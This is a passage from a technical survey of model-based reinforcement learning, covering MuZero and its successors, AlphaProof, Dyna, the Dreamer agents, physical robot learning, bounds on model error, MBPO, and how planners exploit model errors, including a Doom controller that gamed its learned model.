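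- The prediction function gives the policy prior and value of a hidden state: (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).

MuZero encodes the real observations once at the start of each search, then explores using only hidden states. Selection and backup work much as in AlphaZero, except that backup also includes the rewards predicted along the way. Because game scores can be any size, MuZero rescales the Q values to between 0 and 1 before adding the exploration bonus. It checks move legality only at the current position. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned not to predict moves that never occur. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the model should keep predicting the same result.

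For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first observation, and feeds the real actions through the dynamics function for K = 5 steps. It then compares the predictions with what happened:

L = Σ [ ℓʳ(u_(t+k), r^k) + ℓᵛ(z_(t+k), v^k) + ℓᵖ(π_(t+k), p^k) ] + λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to K. The three terms measure how far the predicted reward is from the observed reward u, the predicted value from the return z, and the predicted policy from the search's visit shares π. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari games, z is the sum of discounted rewards over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the value after that.

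None of these terms trains the model to predict observations. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, point out that the hidden state doesn't have to match the true state of the environment either. In the corridor from the first section, a hidden state would have to encode whether a prize is coming, but not the color of the door. A model that predicts rewards and values correctly without reproducing the environment is called value-equivalent.

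MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi without being given the rules, and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, it had a median score of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. The best earlier method, R2D2, which is model-free, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%. Despite its high averages, MuZero scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, and did worse than random play in Skiing.

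MuZero also needed 20 billion frames of Atari play to reach that result. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze repeatedly searches old games again with the latest network to get new training targets. It reached a median score of 731% with 200 million frames per game, which is still far more experience than a robot could gather.

### Learning from two hours of play

EfficientZero was designed to learn from much less data. It was tested on Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) report a mean of 194.3% of the human score and a median of 109.0%, compared with 56.2% and 22.7% for MuZero. DQN, an early model-free method, reached a similar median with 500 times as much data. EfficientZero scored below the human level in 12 of the 26 games.

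Ye and colleagues traced MuZero's poor results to three faults. One was that rewards, values and policies contain too little information to train a good model quickly. EfficientZero therefore also trains the predicted hidden state to match the encoding of the actual next observation, which supplies hundreds of numbers per step. Without this change, the mean score fell from 194% to 88%, the largest drop from removing any of the three fixes. TD-MPC2 later used a similar target. EfficientZero still doesn't predict pixels, but its success suggests that training a model without any targets based on observations, as MuZero does, works well mainly when data is plentiful.

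Another fault was in predicting the timing of rewards. In Pong, a model can easily predict that a paddle that stays still will miss the ball, but not the exact frame on which the player will lose the point. Errors in the predictions for each step add up along a rollout. EfficientZero instead predicts the total reward over several steps. Without this change, its mean score was 148%.

The last fault came from reusing old games. The rewards in them reflect the choices of an earlier, weaker policy, so they understate what the current policy could earn. For older games, EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards and runs a new search from the point where it stops using them. Without this correction, the mean score was about 147%.

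*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to continuous actions, where a tree can't have a branch for every option. Its search samples a limited set of actions, some from the current policy and some from a more spread-out version of it. The system beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks, which included Atari games and simulated robot control from joint measurements and from images.

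### Searching with only a few simulations

AlphaZero's search can make a policy worse when it has fewer simulations than there are moves. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Acting at random with those probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tests the two most probable actions finds that both are worth 0, picks one of them, and earns nothing. If the network then trains on that choice, it learns to avoid the only good action.

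Gumbel MuZero chooses the actions to test by chance. It adds a random number g(a), drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each action's probability and tests the n actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing n different actions according to the policy. It then picks the tested action with the highest

g(a) + log p(a) + σ(q(a))

where q(a) is the value that the search found and σ is any function that rises with q. Without the last term, the rule would just draw one action from the policy. Adding it can change the choice only to an action with a higher value, so the result is at least as good as the policy on average, provided the values are correct. In the example, two draws include the good action about 49% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to the values, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

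When more simulations are available, the search divides them equally among the chosen actions, discards the worse half, and repeats until one action is left. On a 9×9 Go board, Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two simulations per move in training, while MuZero failed with 16 or fewer. With 400 simulations on the full board, it did at least as well as MuZero. The change mainly saves computing time and makes tree search practical when each call to the model requires a lot of computation.

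### Dice and other chance events

MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next state for each action, which suits chess but not backgammon, where the next state also depends on dice. For example, if an agent sees the result of a coin toss and earns 1 for naming it correctly, the state before the toss is worth 1, because the agent will always be able to answer correctly. A model with only one next state has to merge heads and tails, so when the search looks ahead to the agent's answer, either choice seems to be worth 0.5.

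*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which splits each step in two. The model first predicts an *afterstate*, the situation after the agent acts but before any random event. In the puzzle game 2048, this is the board after the player slides the tiles and before a new tile appears in a random place. The model then predicts a probability for each of several possible outcomes, and the search draws one of them each time it reaches the afterstate. Each outcome has its own branch, so the search can plan a different response to each.

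*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* reports that Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best earlier results in 2048 and backgammon, and played Go as well as standard MuZero. According to He (2022), it clearly beat MuZero in the games of chance and did at least as well as earlier methods that had a perfect simulator. Games with hidden information pose a separate difficulty. In poker, for example, a player has to reason about what the opponents know. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero doesn't directly address such games.

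### Why exact rules help

Like the planners in the previous section, tree search tends to favor options that its model overrates. With exact rules, a sequence of moves that ends in checkmate in the search would also end in checkmate in a real game. The value network can still score an unfinished position wrongly, but searching deeper gives the program more chances to correct the error.

MuZero's results fit this explanation. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program more time than the 0.1 seconds per move it had used in training. In Go, it kept improving up to 10 seconds per move and stayed level with a search that used the true rules. In Atari, it stopped improving at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari scores with a policy that acts without deep search. The Go result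 also shows that search can work with a learned model, as long as the model is accurate enough in the positions the search visits. That accuracy is easier to achieve in Go than in most problems, since nothing is hidden or random and a program can play millions of games against itself.

Outside games, the method has therefore worked best where an exact simulator already exists. The simulator for AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems, is Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs. A state is what remains to be proved, and an action is one step of the proof. Lean either rejects the step or returns the exact next state, just as the rules of chess determine the next position. A network suggests steps and estimates how promising each state is, tree search uses both to look for a proof, and the proofs it finds become training data. The search can't get a false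 proof past a sound checker however hard it optimizes, whereas a robot planner can easily find a grasp that works only in its model.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth, which together earned a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. Lean can't check whether a translation matches the original problem, so a mistake in translation can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. AlphaProof also took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six. A year later, language models that write proofs in ordinary prose reached gold-medal scores within the contest's time limit.

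## Training a policy on simulated experience

AlphaZero's network learns much of what its search finds, but the program still searches before every move. An agent that uses only background planning does no search when it acts, so it can control a walking robot that needs a new command 20 times a second. The survey *World Models* describes this approach as moving the computation for planning into training.

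### Dyna

Dyna dates from 1990, when Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described agents that apply one learning algorithm to both real and simulated steps. A version called Dyna-Q keeps two tables. One holds a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The other is the world model, which records what happened the last time the agent took that action there. The agent repeats these steps:

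1. Choose an action a in the current state s, usually the one with the highest Q and occasionally a random one.
2. Carry it out and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Update Q(s, a) from this real step.
4. Store r and s′ in the model as the predicted result of taking a in s.
5. Do the following n times: pick a state at random from those visited so far and an action already tried there, look up the predicted result, and update Q as if it had just happened.

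Both kinds of update follow the rule of Q-learning, a model-free method:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on this step, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes. With n = 0, Dyna-Q is plain Q-learning.

Suppose a corridor has squares A, B and C, followed by a goal that gives a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9, α = 1 and all values starting at 0. On the first trip, only the step from C earns a reward, so only the value of moving forward from C changes, rising to 1. A Q-learning agent needs a second trip to raise the value at B to 0.9 and a third to raise the value at A to 0.81. Dyna-Q can make both updates right after the first trip, with one simulated step from B and then one from A.

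The order of updates matters, because a simulated step from A has no effect until B has a value. In a large problem, this wastes most randomly chosen updates. Prioritized sweeping, a refinement from 1993, works backward from states whose values have just changed, and often finds the best route through a maze 5 to 10 times faster.

The standard test of Dyna-Q is a maze with 47 open squares and a shortest route of 14 steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and then returns to the start. Its first trip takes about 1,700 steps because it has no information about where the goal is. Without simulated updates, the agent needs about 25 trips to get close to the shortest route. With 5 simulated updates per real step, it needs about 5 trips, and with 50 it needs about 3.

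This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of planning, because plain Q-learning passes value back only one square at a time, and model-free methods that update several steps at once would do better. The model in this test returns only transitions that the agent has already experienced, so Dyna-Q is in effect replaying past experience. A model that can predict the results of untried actions could help more, but it could also be wrong in more ways.

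### When the maze changes

Sutton also tested what happens when the stored model goes out of date. In one experiment, a wall closed the short route after 1,000 steps and a longer route opened elsewhere. Dyna-Q's model still contained the short route, so the agent kept heading for it. Each time the agent ran into the wall, it corrected an entry in its model, and simulated updates then lowered the values of the squares leading to the wall. The agent found the other route after about 800 steps. An older version of Dyna, which stored its policy separately from its values, earned almost no reward for the remaining 2,000 steps of the test.

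In another experiment, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the long route stayed open. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut because its model still had a wall there, and nothing it observed on the long route corrected the model. More simulation made the problem worse, because every simulated update reinforced the old route. The agent in the corridor made the same mistake when it stopped checking the door because its estimate of p was low.

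A variant called Dyna-Q+ did find the shortcut. It adds a bonus of κ√τ to the reward for an action the agent has not tried for τ real steps, where κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.001, an action untried for 2,500 steps gets a bonus of 0.05. Simulated updates spread these bonuses backward like any other reward, so the agent can plan a long trip to check a part of the maze it hasn't visited recently. These trips use steps that could have earned reward, so in a world that never changes, Dyna-Q+ eventually earns less than Dyna-Q.

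### How Dreamer trains a policy

Dreamer, a series of agents whose development was led by Danijar Hafner, replaces Dyna's tables with neural networks because a table cannot hold every image a camera might produce. It also replaces Dyna's single simulated steps with short rollouts. Its predecessor, PlaNet (2018), learned a compact model from images but searched for actions at decision time. The first Dreamer (2019) kept that type of model and trained a policy inside it, as Ha and Schmidhuber had done with a simpler controller in 2018. This version handled only continuous actions. DreamerV2 passed human scores on Atari, and DreamerV3 extended the method to many kinds of task.

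As Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe it, DreamerV3's world model has these parts:

- A sequence model keeps a memory of the past: h_t = f(h_(t−1), z_(t−1), a_(t−1)).
- An encoder combines that memory with the new observation x_t to produce a compact code z_t.
- A dynamics predictor guesses the code from the memory alone, without the observation.
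- Other networks use the memory and the code to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation.

The memory and the code make up the state s_t. In a rollout there is no observation to encode, so the model uses the guessed code instead. Training therefore pulls the guess toward the encoder's code. It also pulls the code toward the guess, with a tenth of the weight, so that the encoder produces codes that are easier to predict. The encoder can't give every image the same code, because each code has to contain enough information to redraw the image. LeWorldModel prevents the same failure by spreading its encodings out.

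The agent practices by taking states from its recorded experience and rolling the model forward about 15 steps from each. The policy, called the *actor*, chooses the actions, while the value function, called the *critic*, estimates the return from each state. Because the rollouts consist of codes, not images, one graphics card can run thousands at once.

The critic's target for each state mixes predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates of later states:

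R_t = r_t + γc_t [ (1 − λ) v(s_(t+1)) + λR_(t+1) ], with R_T = v(s_T) at the end of the rollout

Here v is the critic's estimate and c_t is 1 if the model predicts that the episode continues and 0 if it predicts the end. With λ = 0, the target uses one predicted reward and then relies on the critic. With λ = 1, it uses every predicted reward in the rollout and relies on the critic only for the last state. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95 and γ to 0.997.

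For example, suppose a two-step rollout has γ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and predicted rewards of 0 and then 1, and the critic values its three states at 2.5, 2 and 4. Calculating the returns backward from the last state gives R₂ = 4, R₁ = 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and R₀ = 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4.6) = 2.97. Training raises the critic's estimate of the first state from 2.5 toward 2.97, and of the middle state from 2 toward 4.6.

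The actor learns to maximize

Σ [ (R_t − v(s_t)) / max(1, S) × log π(a_t | s_t) + ηH(π) ]

where the first factor is held fixed during the update. In the example, the first action led to a return 0.47 higher than the critic expected, so the actor becomes more likely to choose it. An action that did worse than expected becomes less likely. H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random it is, and the small weight η rewards the actor for continuing to explore. S is the spread between low and high returns. Dividing by it lets the same η work in a game that pays single points and one that pays thousands. When S is below 1, the formula leaves returns as they are, since magnifying tiny differences would mostly magnify noise.

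The actor learns only from rollouts. The critic also trains, to a lesser extent, on recorded rewards, which helps when rewards are hard to predict. Neither can alter the world model. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) points out that if they could, the model's predictions would become too optimistic, since changing the prediction may be the easiest way to raise a predicted return.

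### DreamerV3's results

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots. DreamerV3 beat Proximal Policy Optimization, which also used fixed settings, in every group of tasks. It also beat or matched most methods that specialists had tuned for a single group. On 30 tasks set in 3D environments, it did better after 100 million steps than two leading model-free agents did after a billion. On Atari 100k, which allows two hours of play per game, EfficientZero still had the best published score. Hafner and colleagues call that comparison difficult because EfficientZero restarted levels early.

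They also removed parts of the training signal on 14 tasks and found that performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations, and much less on predicting rewards and values. This fits EfficientZero's results, which improved on MuZero's mostly by adding a training target based on observations.

The best-known result comes from Minecraft, where a player has to collect wood, make tools, and dig for iron before reaching diamonds. DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on the way. It started from random play, with no human data, and trained for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. It found at least one diamond in all ten training runs. Hafner and colleagues also trained three model-free methods for comparison, and none of them found any diamonds.

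At the end of training, however, DreamerV3 was finding diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. The two figures are compatible because each agent played so many episodes. An episode lasts at most 36,000 steps, so 100 million steps contain at least 2,700 episodes, and a 0.4% success rate over that many would produce about 11 diamonds. The agent could find diamonds, but not reliably. It also had some help, since it received its inventory as a list of numbers and could craft an item with a single command.

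A rollout of 15 steps covers less than a second of Minecraft, while experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so DreamerV3 never simulated the whole task. The critic had to pass the value of a diamond back through many overlapping rollouts, much as Dyna-Q passes value back from C to B to A.

### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded from paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. Learning without live practice matters for robots because a half-trained policy can break things while it gathers experience.

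The agent has 2 billion parameters, of which 400 million compress the video and 1.6 billion predict what comes next. It trains in three stages:

1. The world model learns to predict the recorded video from past frames and actions.
2. The agent learns to imitate the players' actions on 20 short tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict when a task is complete.
3. The policy practices in rollouts that start from recorded situations, while the world model stays fixed.

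Two precautions in the second stage keep the model from predicting success too often. Half the training clips show a player completing one of the tasks, so the researchers train the video predictions only on the other half, which they sample evenly from all the recordings. They also hide the current task from the part of the network that predicts the video. Otherwise, that part could learn to predict a diamond because the task is to mine one, regardless of what the agent does.

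In the third stage, the policy minimizes

L = 0.5 × (average log π(a | s) over worse-than-expected actions) − 0.5 × (average log π(a | s) over better-than-expected actions) + 0.3 × KL(π, π₀)

The first two terms make actions that turn out worse than expected less likely and those that turn out better more likely. They ignore how much better or worse, so tasks with large returns don't dominate training. The last term keeps the agent close to what people do, using KL to measure how far the policy has moved from π₀, the imitation policy from the second stage. Other methods for learning from recordings instead subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain.

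Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game. The comparison agents all learned by imitation. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, learned from 270,000 hours of online video, using actions that a separate network inferred from the footage. Another agent started from Gemma 3, a general model for images and text. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained a given item.

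| Agent | Log | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 84.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 97.3 | 86.5 | 53.8 | 26.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from Gemma 3 | 98.5 | 94.1 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from the world model | 99.6 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
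| Dreamer 4 | 99.1 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows show the effect of simulated practice, the third stage of training, because Dreamer 4 is the agent in the second-to-last row with that stage added. Practice made no difference for logs, which the agent almost always got without it. It raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The diamond result is weaker evidence because 0.7% is only seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes.

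A larger part of the improvement came from learning to predict video. Starting the imitator from the world model instead of from scratch raised its success rate with iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%, before any simulated practice. Learning what follows from each action apparently helps a network choose actions, even if it never runs a rollout.

Dreamer 4 used about 100 times less data than VPT, but simulated practice doesn't explain all of the difference. An imitator trained from scratch on the same small dataset, without being told its current task, made a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of episodes, while VPT never made one. Real recorded actions seem to be far more useful for training than guessed ones. In an earlier experiment, VPT reached diamonds after another 194,000 hours of practice in the actual game.

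During the test, Dreamer 4 also followed a script written by people, which gave it 25 subtasks in order, from mining logs to mining diamonds. Without such prompts, the imitator built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 16.9% with them. Researchers similarly supplied intermediate pictures when they tested V-JEPA 2 on robots. Dreamer 4's success rate of 0.7% isn't comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because DreamerV3 worked without a script or recordings and had shorter episodes and simpler controls.

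To check Dreamer 4's world model itself, Hafner and colleagues had a person try 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, partly because Oasis would add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model keeps only 9.6 seconds of play in memory, and items in its simulated inventory sometimes change for no reason.

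The model needed few recorded actions to learn what the controls do. With action labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it achieved 85% of the improvement that full labeling gave on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. If this holds outside Minecraft, a robot's model could learn mostly from ordinary video, which is plentiful, with only a little data from the robot itself. Hafner and colleagues trained the same design on robot recordings and found that people could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects, but they didn't train a robot policy in it.

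### Learning on physical robots

Wu and colleagues had already trained DreamerV2 on four physical robots, without a simulator or demonstrations. One, a four-legged robot, started on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later, and was walking after an hour. A computer trained the model and the policy while the robot moved. The researchers then began knocking the robot over with a pole, and within 10 minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. Soft Actor-Critic, a model-free method, learned to roll over within an hour but not to stand. The learning curve comes from a single run, and people had to move the robot whenever it reached the edge of the training area.

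Using Dreamer, two robot arms learned to move objects between bins from camera images. A grasp earned 1 point, dropping the object in the same bin lost 1, and dropping it in the other bin earned 10. After 8 hours, one arm was moving 2.5 objects per minute, approaching the rate of people using a joystick. Two model-free methods learned only to pick objects up and drop them in the same bin, for a net score of zero. Wu and colleagues suspect that these methods needed more experience than a real arm could provide. On a small wheeled robot that had to drive to a fixed spot, however, a model-free method did about as well as Dreamer.

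The second arm was near a window and had trained only after dark. At sunrise, strong light fell across the scene and the arm's performance collapsed. It recovered after about 5 more hours of training, less time than it would have needed to learn from scratch. The recovery resembles Dyna's blocked maze, where failures in the real world supplied the data to correct the model.

### Work in 2026

Newer work applies the same method to larger video models and robot policies. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses one type of model for both kinds of planning. It searches for actions at decision time in the game Flappy Bird and trains an actor and a critic on rollouts for Atari Boxing. As in Dreamer 4, the actor first learns to imitate recorded play.

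One obstacle is the amount of computation required, because many video models produce each frame by removing noise in dozens of small steps. Dreamer 4 uses four steps per frame. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), the Horizon Imagination method works on several future frames at once, which makes longer rollouts practical.

A harder problem is that practice changes the policy, which then reaches states that are less common in the model's training data. According to the survey, a fixed simulator fails most often in those states. To address this, World-VLA-Loop, a system that improves robot policies inside a video model, adds the updated policy's runs to the model's training data and repeats the process. Dreamer 4 can't do this when it has only recordings, so it relies on the KL term to keep the policy near situations the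 recordings cover.

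## How model errors grow and how planners exploit them

DreamerV3 trains its policy in rollouts of about 15 steps, even for tasks that last thousands. Longer rollouts would let the policy learn from more distant consequences, but they would also contain more mistakes. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, a 15-step rollout is entirely correct 86% of the time, a 50-step rollout about 60% and a 100-step rollout 37%.

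How much an early mistake matters later depends on the environment. Suppose a model adds an error of 1 mm to a robot's position at every step. If earlier errors stay the same size, the total after 50 steps is 50 mm. If they shrink by 10% per step, as they might for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, the total never exceeds 10 mm. If they grow by 10% per step, as they might for a pole tipping over, the total reaches 1.2 m after 50 steps. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) gives the example of a robot that falls after a small disturbance to its leg and then collects many negative rewards.

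A rollout can also drift into states unlike any in the training data, where the model is less accurate. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) recorded 450 steps of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and replayed the same actions 1,000 times in a learned model. The predictions gradually spread apart and lost the regular hopping motion.

### How much return a model error can cost

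Janner and colleagues proved a limit on how far a policy's true return can fall below the return that the model predicts:

η ≥ η̂ − [ 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ) ]

- η is the policy's true expected return, and η̂ is its expected return in the model.
- r_max is the largest possible reward.
- ε_m is the model error. It measures the distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state and reward, averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits, at the time step where this average is worst. The distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.
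- ε_π is the policy change, the same kind of distance between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the data-collecting policy, in the state where they differ most.
- 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. It appears squared because an error at one step can affect the rewards at all later steps.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, the model error is 0.01 and the policy hasn't changed. The bound then permits a gap of 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 198. Returns can't exceed 100 in this problem, so the bound rules nothing out. Fan and Ramadge later proved a version without the factor of 2, which permits a gap of 99.

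The bound is loose, but a 1% error in the model can still cause a large error in the predicted return. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance of breaking for good after each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a model that leaves out this risk predicts a return of 100, while the true return is 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.

### Short rollouts from real states

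That bound applies to rollouts that run from the start of a task to its end. Janner and colleagues also analyzed *branched rollouts*, which start from a state that the agent really visited and run for only k steps in the model:

η ≥ η_branch − 2r_max [ γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π / (1 − γ) + k (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ) ]

The terms with powers of γ arise because the starting states come from the old policy. They shrink as k grows, since the new policy then controls more of the simulated behavior. The last term accounts for model error over k steps. Adding one step to the rollout reduces the shrinking terms by a total of γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ), which is at most ε_π / (1 − γ), but increases the last term by at least 2ε_π / (1 − γ). An extra step therefore always increases the sum of the terms, and the guarantee is strongest at k = 0, which means never using the model.

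This conclusion depends on the 2ε_π in the last term, a worst-case estimate of how much a model's error grows when the policy changes. Janner and colleagues instead measured this growth. They trained models on one policy's data, kept improving the policy, and tested the models on the new policies' behavior. The errors grew as the policy changed, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

If ε_m′ is the model's error under the new policy, an extra step adds a penalty of only ε_m′ / (1 − γ) and is worth taking as long as γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and a policy change ε_π of 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps for an error of 0.05, 11 steps for an error of 0.09, and zero for any error above 0.1. The model is therefore worth using when its errors are smaller than the mismatch between the old data and the new policy.

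Fan and Ramadge object that this analysis doesn't cover the experiments it was meant to explain. Janner and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, and total variation between two deterministic predictions is 1 whenever they differ at all. Fan and Ramadge derived other bounds that depend on the size of the error, and found that branched rollouts help in deterministic environments too. For random environments, with the same numbers as before and rollouts that average 10 steps, the gap their bound allows falls from 99 to 19. Their bound also gets tighter as rollouts get shorter, but they point out that a policy trained on rollouts of zero length would ignore the future. In a typical simulated running task, where the reward is speed minus a penalty for effort, such a policy would learn not to move.

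The algorithm that Janner and colleagues built on this analysis, *model-based policy optimization* (MBPO), works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on all the real steps so far.
2. Take a real step with the current policy and store it.
3. Pick 400 stored states at random and run a k-step rollout from each with the current policy, choosing one of the networks at random for every step.
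4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the simulated steps, using Soft Actor-Critic. Then go back to step 2, retraining the ensemble at regular intervals.

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic did after 3 million. On Hopper, it needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of experience. MBPO's final performance was similar to that of the best model-free methods. Soft Actor-Critic learned only slightly faster when given as many updates as MBPO but no simulated data, so most of MBPO's advantage came from the model.

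The best schedule for Hopper lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, while 200-step rollouts did worse and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Errors can't compound over a single step, but the agent can still try its current policy's action in any state it has visited.

### Why planners pick the errors

Compounding errors make predictions worse on average, and a planner then tends to choose plans that the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. A planner that picks the plan with the highest prediction will overestimate its value by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, even though the model isn't biased. With 10,000 plans, the average overestimate is about 3.9 standard deviations.

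Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value does no harm when the plans are equally good, but it can when the model is less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose 50 familiar plans are each worth 1, and the model's predictions for them have a standard deviation of 0.1. Another 50 plans lead into unfamiliar states and are each worth 0, and the predictions for them have a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 1.2 among the familiar plans and about 2.2 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will choose a worthless plan more than 99% of the time.

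Training a policy in a model also exploits the model's errors, because each update favors whatever the model overrates. *RENEW* (2026) proposes using preference data to fix this.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation more broadly, calling a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is reversed. The paper proves that exploitability in this sense is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. This result is weaker than it may sound, because a model can rank two bad policies in the wrong order and still lead a planner to a good one.

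In practice, short rollouts seem to leave little model error to exploit. Janner and colleagues found that the predicted and real returns of a policy trained with MBPO on Hopper were highly correlated. Across their tasks, the models tended to underestimate real returns.

### An agent that cheated at Doom

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

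Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict a probability distribution over the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to play entirely inside this model.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. These tricks don't exist in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller had access to the model's internal memory, which made the tricks easier to find, much as access to a game engine's memory would.

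They addressed this by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's sampled predictions are. Tricks are less dependable at higher temperatures. The table gives average survival times for controllers trained at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
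| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the controller beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. At 1.30, the controller learned less because the model was so unpredictable, although its scores varied less from game to game.

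At a temperature of 0.10, the model almost always produces its most likely prediction, so the monsters never fire whatever the controller does. The controller has no reason to learn to dodge, so this result isn't really a case of cheating. Adjusting the temperature as a remedy requires trials in the real game, because nobody knows the right value in advance.

### Less accurate models call for shorter horizons

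Planners often look less far ahead than the task requires to save computing time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that looking less far ahead can also produce better decisions when the planner has estimated its model from limited data. They distinguished the discount factor that defines success in the task, γ_eval, from a smaller one, γ, that the planner uses.

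They say a shorter horizon helps because it prevents overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in a small sample. When γ is 0, only immediate rewards count. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy can be the best, however wrong the model is about what happens next. As γ rises, more policies could be the best, depending on the transitions. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be the best when γ is close enough to 1. A planner with little data then has many candidates to choose from, and some will look good by chance, like the best-looking of the 100 plans.

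Jiang and colleagues proved that the loss from planning in the estimated model is at most

(γ_eval − γ) R_max / [ (1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ) ] + [ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² ] × √[ log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n ]

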